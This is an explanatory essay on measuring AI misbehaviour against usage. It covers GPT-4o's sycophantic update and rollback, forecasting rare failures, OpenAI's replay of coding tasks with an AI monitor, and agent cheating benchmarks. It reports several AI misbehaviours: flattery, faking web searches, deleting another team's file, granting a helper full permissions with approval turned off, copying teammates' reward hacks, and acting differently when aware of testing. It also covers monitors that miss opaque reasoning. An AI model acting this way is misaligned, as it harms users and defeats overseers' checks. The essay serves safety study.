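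These changes address what went wrong in April, when OpenAI overruled its testers' impressions because a user trial had gone well. But OpenAI did not say how much sycophancy would block a release, and the promise is not part of its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI later added safeguards for the users most at risk. In September, its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In October, the company added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm.

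### Later measurements

The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that the version of GPT-4o OpenAI restored after withdrawing the update was still sycophantic. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy in February 2026.

OpenAI's October 2025 results for GPT-5 cover related behaviour, such as encouraging delusions or emotional dependence. Clinicians compared its responses in difficult conversations with GPT-4o's and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones. They agreed with one another on which responses were undesirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so the measured improvement depends partly on who is judging.

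OpenAI also reported a larger improvement in tests than in real use. In difficult test conversations about mental health, the share of unsatisfactory responses fell by 89%, from 73% with the previous version of GPT-5 to 8% with the new one. OpenAI estimated that the share fell by 65% in challenging mental health conversations in real use. It had selected test conversations that were likely to go wrong, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

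Sycophancy may also become harder to detect as developers train against it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman (2025) that a developer who tries to teach a model not to flatter might instead teach it not to flatter "when it'll be obvious". Users noticed the April update because its flattery was crude, and they might not have complained about a model that agreed with them more subtly.

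### What the courts have decided

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT caused the harms that users and their families allege, and no settlement by OpenAI appears to be public. Fortune (2026) reported that Google and Character.AI, another chatbot company, had settled similar cases in January.

The rulings against OpenAI so far are procedural. In February 2026 a California court put twelve cases under joint management. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes claims that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a case about a man who killed his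 mother and then himself.

The best-known case is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months. He died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the April update, so his case can't be about that update. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports that his parents blame OpenAI's decision to launch GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

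More claims followed in October 2026. Eight states sued OpenAI, citing sycophancy as evidence that the company tried to make users dependent on its product (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). In another suit, parents allege that ChatGPT helped their daughter reduce her medication to zero before she died (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*).

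Collections of cases do not establish cause either. The Human Line Project, a support group, has gathered about 300 reports of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. Because GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model for more than a year, it would probably account for many of the reports even if it were no worse than other chatbots.

### Gradual rollout as a control on exposure

OpenAI argues that tests can't anticipate every problem and that real use helps it find subtle ones. On this view, a developer can limit the harm from an unknown fault by releasing a model gradually and withdrawing it quickly. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o on its own servers without any action from users, but it could not recall GPT-2 after publishing the weights.

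| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored early use, concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed its standing instructions late on Sunday night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Announced that free users had the old version back |

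MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reported that OpenAI was still restoring the old version for paying subscribers on Tuesday. Even so, the company found a fault that its tests had missed and began correcting it about three days after the release started. A product that OpenAI could not change remotely would have exposed people to the fault for much longer.

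But the rollout was barely gradual, since OpenAI released the update to everyone in about a day and then spent two days watching how it behaved. If the company had stopped at 1% of users for the weekend, about 5 million weekly users would still have had the new version, which would have provided plenty of evidence. In the hypothetical example above, about 55 people would have been harmed instead of 5,500.

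A slower rollout would have helped only if OpenAI had looked for sycophancy. The update had already passed a limited release, the small user trial, because users liked being flattered. After the full release, public complaints revealed a problem that OpenAI's own measurements had missed. If only 1% of users had received the update, OpenAI might have had to find the flattery by reading conversations instead.

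A weekend of monitoring is also too short to detect harm that develops over weeks. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had been receiving strange emails since March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. It also reports that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

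Restoring the old model could not undo what people had already done on the new one's advice. Someone who had stopped taking medication would not necessarily start again after the rollback. Without searching for signs of distress, OpenAI also had little way to find the people who might need help.

A model becomes harder to withdraw as users grow attached to it. OpenAI reversed the April update within days, but when it tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored access to GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Some said they owed GPT-4o a great deal, and one man told the Wall Street Journal that it had talked him out of suicide.

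By early 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day, but The Decoder notes that this could mean hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 21 months after its launch. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that developers can still use it through the API.

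## Measuring how often a model misbehaves apart from how much it is used

OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy only after releasing the update to everyone. To catch such a fault earlier, a developer needs to estimate before release how often the new model will misbehave, but ordinary tests are often too small to reveal rare faults.

### Forecasting the riskiest query

A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that gets a harmless answer in a test might get a harmful one in 1% of repeats. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this percentage the query's elicitation probability. Testers can use it to spot a danger even when every answer they have seen was harmless.

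Suppose a model answers n queries once each, and their elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ. The chance of at least one bad answer is:

> 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ covers the special case in which every query is equally risky. In practice, a few queries often account for much of the risk, so Jones and colleagues forecast the highest probability of misbehavior in a much larger set of queries.

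In an invented example, the riskiest query in a set of 100 typically has a 0.1% (10⁻³) chance of producing a bad answer, and the riskiest in a set of 1,000 has a 1% (10⁻²) chance. When the set grew tenfold, the exponent shrank in size by a third, from −3 to −2. The method assumes that it will keep shrinking by a third with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one produces a bad answer | Source |
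|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 26% | Forecast |

The model is the same in every row, and only the number of queries changes.

Jones and colleagues use ten points rather than two. They give each query in the sample a score, −log(−log p), and plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. They then fit a straight line and extend it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect such a line for many kinds of data.

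The line describes how the model responds to one kind of query. The number of queries is a separate input, so a developer could forecast the risk for 10,000 queries and then for 10 million without running new tests.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues made most of their forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Some queries were attempts to get dangerous chemical or biological information out of Claude models, and others tested for misaligned actions. For comparison, the researchers tried a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

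| Forecast | Typical error of the line | Typical error of the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: risk of the riskiest query | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Misuse: share of queries above a set level of risk | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful answer | 20-fold | 330-fold |
| Misaligned actions: share of instructions that lead to one | 11-fold | 13,000-fold |

(These are averages on a logarithmic scale, converted into multiples.)

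The line is clearly the better method, but some forecasts were very bad, which the first row doesn't show. About 72% of the forecasts of the riskiest query were within a factor of ten. Since the typical error was 50-fold, the others must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of these errors involved tiny probabilities, and the forecasts were off by less than two percentage points on average. Overestimates are better than underestimates in a safety forecast, and the line gave too low a figure only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

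The tests of misaligned actions used 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that fit a model to a particular job. Under each prompt, the model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The hardest and most useful cases were those in which no sampled prompt raised the probability of the misaligned answer above 50%. In these cases, the forecast of the highest probability was off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the bell curve. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

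They also assumed that queries after release would be of the same kind as those in the sample. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries but tested it only on sets up to about 1,000 times larger than the sample.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* why a longer extrapolation can fail. Suppose one prompt in 100 million belongs to a rare type that makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably include none of these, while a deployment of ten billion would include about 100. The line fitted to the test describes only the ordinary prompts, so the forecast is too low. When Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, it underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models they tested.

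The proposed remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures fall closer to the line. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but the median improvement on the toxic prompts was only about threefold. The remedy also requires a developer to change a model to measure it.

Another obstacle is that finding a small elicitation probability by repetition takes many attempts. If a query goes wrong once in 10,000 attempts, testers who try it 500 times have only a 5% chance of seeing the failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer attempts. The researchers make a deliberately unsafe version of the model, count its failures, and correct for how much more likely it was than the original to produce each answer. They can then estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500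 samples.

### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation relies on a large sample of real use instead of extrapolation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works:

1. Staff take a random sample of recent conversations with a released model, after removing personal details.
2. They cut each conversation just after a message from the user, and the new model writes the next reply.
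3. An AI grader labels each reply. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast for the new model.
4. After release, staff run the same grader on real conversations to check the forecast.

The researchers tested this on ChatGPT with 20 kinds of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million conversations. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation usually predicted the direction of the change correctly. But for GPT-5.4 it was no more accurate overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before.

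The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated software and the real product. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

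Coding agents are harder to simulate because they run commands and change files. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. A second AI therefore supplies the results of the commands, using the original record and a copy of the code from that time.

### The break-even point for GPT-6 Astra

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. An AI monitor rated each result from 0 to 4. A rating of 3 meant that a reasonable user would probably not expect the action and would strongly object to it. Astra received 34 ratings of 3 (0.063% of tasks), Sol received 73 (0.135%), and neither received a 4.

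If staff give Astra about 2.15 times as many tasks as they gave Sol (73 divided by 34), the expected number of severe flags will be the same as before. Minor flags, those rated 1 or 2, appeared in 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of Sol's, so only about 1.43 times as many tasks would cancel that improvement.

| | Severe flags | Tasks with minor flags |
|---|---|---|
| Sol, 1 million tasks | 1,346 | 194,600 |
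| Astra, 1 million tasks | 627 | 136,200 |
| Astra, 1.5 million tasks | 941 | 204,300 |
| Astra, 2.15 million tasks | 1,348 | 292,800 |

With 50% more use, then, Astra would cause fewer severe problems than Sol but more minor ones.

With wider permissions, a smaller increase in tasks would cancel the gain. If access to more systems made each of Astra's severe actions 43% more damaging, 50% more tasks would be enough, since 1.5 × 1.43 is about 2.15.

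The figure of 2.15 is uncertain because the counts are small. If the flags are independent, the 95% range is about 1.4 to 3.2. Astra is very probably better than Sol on these tasks, but a company that doubled its use could not be confident of having fewer severe incidents. The comparison also depends on the baseline. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.6 system card that those models were more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended, so part of Astra's improvement may have only reversed that change.

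### What the replay may have missed

OpenAI describes the result as evidence about its internal use, not a direct measure of safety for customers, whose tasks are different. The result may also be limited as evidence about internal use, because staff chose the replayed tasks for older models and may give Astra more ambitious ones. Each replay also covered only one turn of the model's work, so it could miss problems that build up over several turns.

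The simulated commands also introduce some error, but OpenAI used the same simulator for both models. An error that affected them equally would cancel out in the comparison, so the ratio of 2.15 is probably more reliable than either rate.

The monitor relies on a model's written reasoning, and Astra's reveals less than Sol's, so the monitor's errors may not cancel out when the two models are compared. If it caught 90% of Sol's severe actions but only 70% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 81 and 49, and the break-even point would fall to 1.67. Evaluators can avoid depending on an AI judge by planting a shortcut in a task and using a program to detect whether the model took it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this for a well-known set of coding tasks. The method is dependable for the planted shortcuts but can't count any others.

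Evaluation awareness seems a smaller problem here than in specially written tests. In the ChatGPT study, an AI detector classed about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, and at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations. The coding replay was less convincing. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original records. After OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. Awareness that Astra stated in its reasoning therefore can't explain the difference, but unstated awareness still could.

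OpenAI also showed another model pairs of real and simulated records and asked which was real. The model picked Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The simulation was therefore close to realistic but sometimes recognisable.

### Cheating rates on chosen scenarios

Outsiders can't replay a company's private records, but they can use public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on a public set of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. However, the public set consists of chats and includes little of the work that agents now do.

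Another option is to write new scenarios. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one scenario, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent that was asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The published score is the average cheating rate over 25 scenarios:

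| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Differences this large are useful to anyone choosing a model, and they come from one independent tester who used the same scenarios for every model. But the average weights each scenario equally, however common that kind of work is. Suppose one model always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24, while another cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario. The first model's average is 4%, half the second's. But at a company where 30% of the work resembles that one scenario, the first model would cheat in 30% of tasks and the second in 8%.

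Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such cheating is a warning about how a model would behave in more serious settings. This is plausible, but the score doesn't measure how much worse the model would behave there. For example, GPT-6 Astra behaved well in OpenAI's planted-target test but less well in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations.

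Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, 121 of which an AI classifier rated as severe. The complaints concern real work but, like the companies' incident counts, lack a total number of tasks. Gray Swan's tests have the opposite weakness, because the number of runs is known but not how closely they match real use.

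### Crashes per mile

Driverless car companies, by contrast, report both events and the distance driven. California's vehicle regulator, the DMV, requires companies testing these cars to report their yearly mileage and each time a safety driver had to take over because of a fault or other concern. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Doubling Waymo's fleet would not by itself change that percentage.

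Regulators approve a self-driving car only for an "operational design domain", the places and conditions in which it may drive. To expand to cities including San Diego and Sacramento, Waymo needed the regulator's approval for the wider domain. It then submitted an updated passenger safety plan to a second state agency. Under most AI companies' frameworks, by contrast, a model can move into new kinds of work without a new assessment.

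On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. City service continued, at more than half a million rides a week. The state could restrict the one setting where the cars had gone wrong without deciding whether they were safe in general. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so its injury rate would not have revealed the problem, since even a good rate covers only the events it counts.

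The comparison with driving is limited because miles are more uniform than tasks, and a crash is harder to overlook than a false claim in a report. Unlike a car, a model can also gain new abilities when a user connects it to another app.

### The objection that the two can't be separated

Multiplying a model's rate of misbehavior by how much it is used assumes that the rate stays the same as use changes, and there are good reasons to doubt this.

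Wider permissions give a model new opportunities to misbehave, such as a password to misuse or another agent's trick to copy. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents copy each other's cheating, in experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated if they had seen the cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Access to other agents' work changed the models' behaviour without any retraining.

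How often a model misbehaves also depends on its instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks and found that the strictest warning against cheating reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more after being warned, so a ranking of models made with one set of instructions may not hold with another.

A model's behaviour can also change its exposure. In one of the replayed coding tasks, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to fix failing code. Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off the approval step. The monitor counted this as one severe action, but on a live system the helper would have kept running every hour with more access than the user intended.

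People give a better-behaved model more to do, which Anthropic compares to hiring a seasoned mountaineering guide for harder climbs. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested, so the rate of misbehavior measured in a test may differ from the rate in deployment.

### A separate rate for each setting

These points are a strong argument against giving a model a single misbehaviour rate, but a much weaker one against estimating a rate for each setting and describing that setting. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) treats the probability of bad behaviour as a property of a model together with a distribution of prompts. Its estimates for the same model changed substantially when the distribution changed. A useful description of a setting would therefore include the kind of task, the model's tools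 and instructions, whether other agents are present, and how often a person checks the work.

Growing trust then appears as a change in the mix of settings. In this invented example, the new model misbehaves half as often as the old one in both kinds of work, but people use it for five times as many agent tasks:

| | Chats | Misaligned actions per 100,000 chats | Agent tasks | Misaligned actions per 100,000 agent tasks | Total misaligned actions |
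|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 9 million | 2 | 1 million | 100 | 1,180 |
| New model | 5 million | 1 | 5 million | 50 | 2,550 |

Both models did 10 million tasks, so the new model's average rate of misaligned actions is more than twice as high, even though its rate is lower in every setting. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they compare death rates in a young country and an old one, so they apply each country's rates by age group to one common population. If the new model had done the old model's mix of work, it would have produced 590 misaligned actions, half the old total. Readers can use that figure to judge how the model changed, and the actual total of 2,550 to judge what its users experienced. They could calculate both if a developer published the rates and the number of tasks in each setting.

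New permissions are harder to handle because a new setting has no past tasks to replay. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can access. The developer has to observe the new setting directly, on a small scale. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a trial with a model built to work for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole tasks, and then restored limited access. Because the model was doing real work, the trial exposed OpenAI to some of the risk it was trying to measure.

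Developers can more easily check whether testing changes a model's behaviour by running the same grader on simulated tasks before release and real tasks afterwards. A model that behaves well only in tests will show a higher rate of misbehaviour in real use. This comparison only detects faults that the grader can recognise, so it would miss a model that hides its misbehaviour equally well in both settings.

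Dividing the data by setting also leaves less data for each one. To show with 95% confidence that a model misbehaves less than once in a million tasks, a developer needs about 3 million tasks without a failure. Showing this separately for each of 100 settings takes about 300 million. A company with a popular product could collect that many tasks for common kinds of work, and could combine settings that turn out to have similar rates. It will not have enough data on rare, catastrophic actions in unusual settings, so it will have to rely more on restricting what the model can access there.
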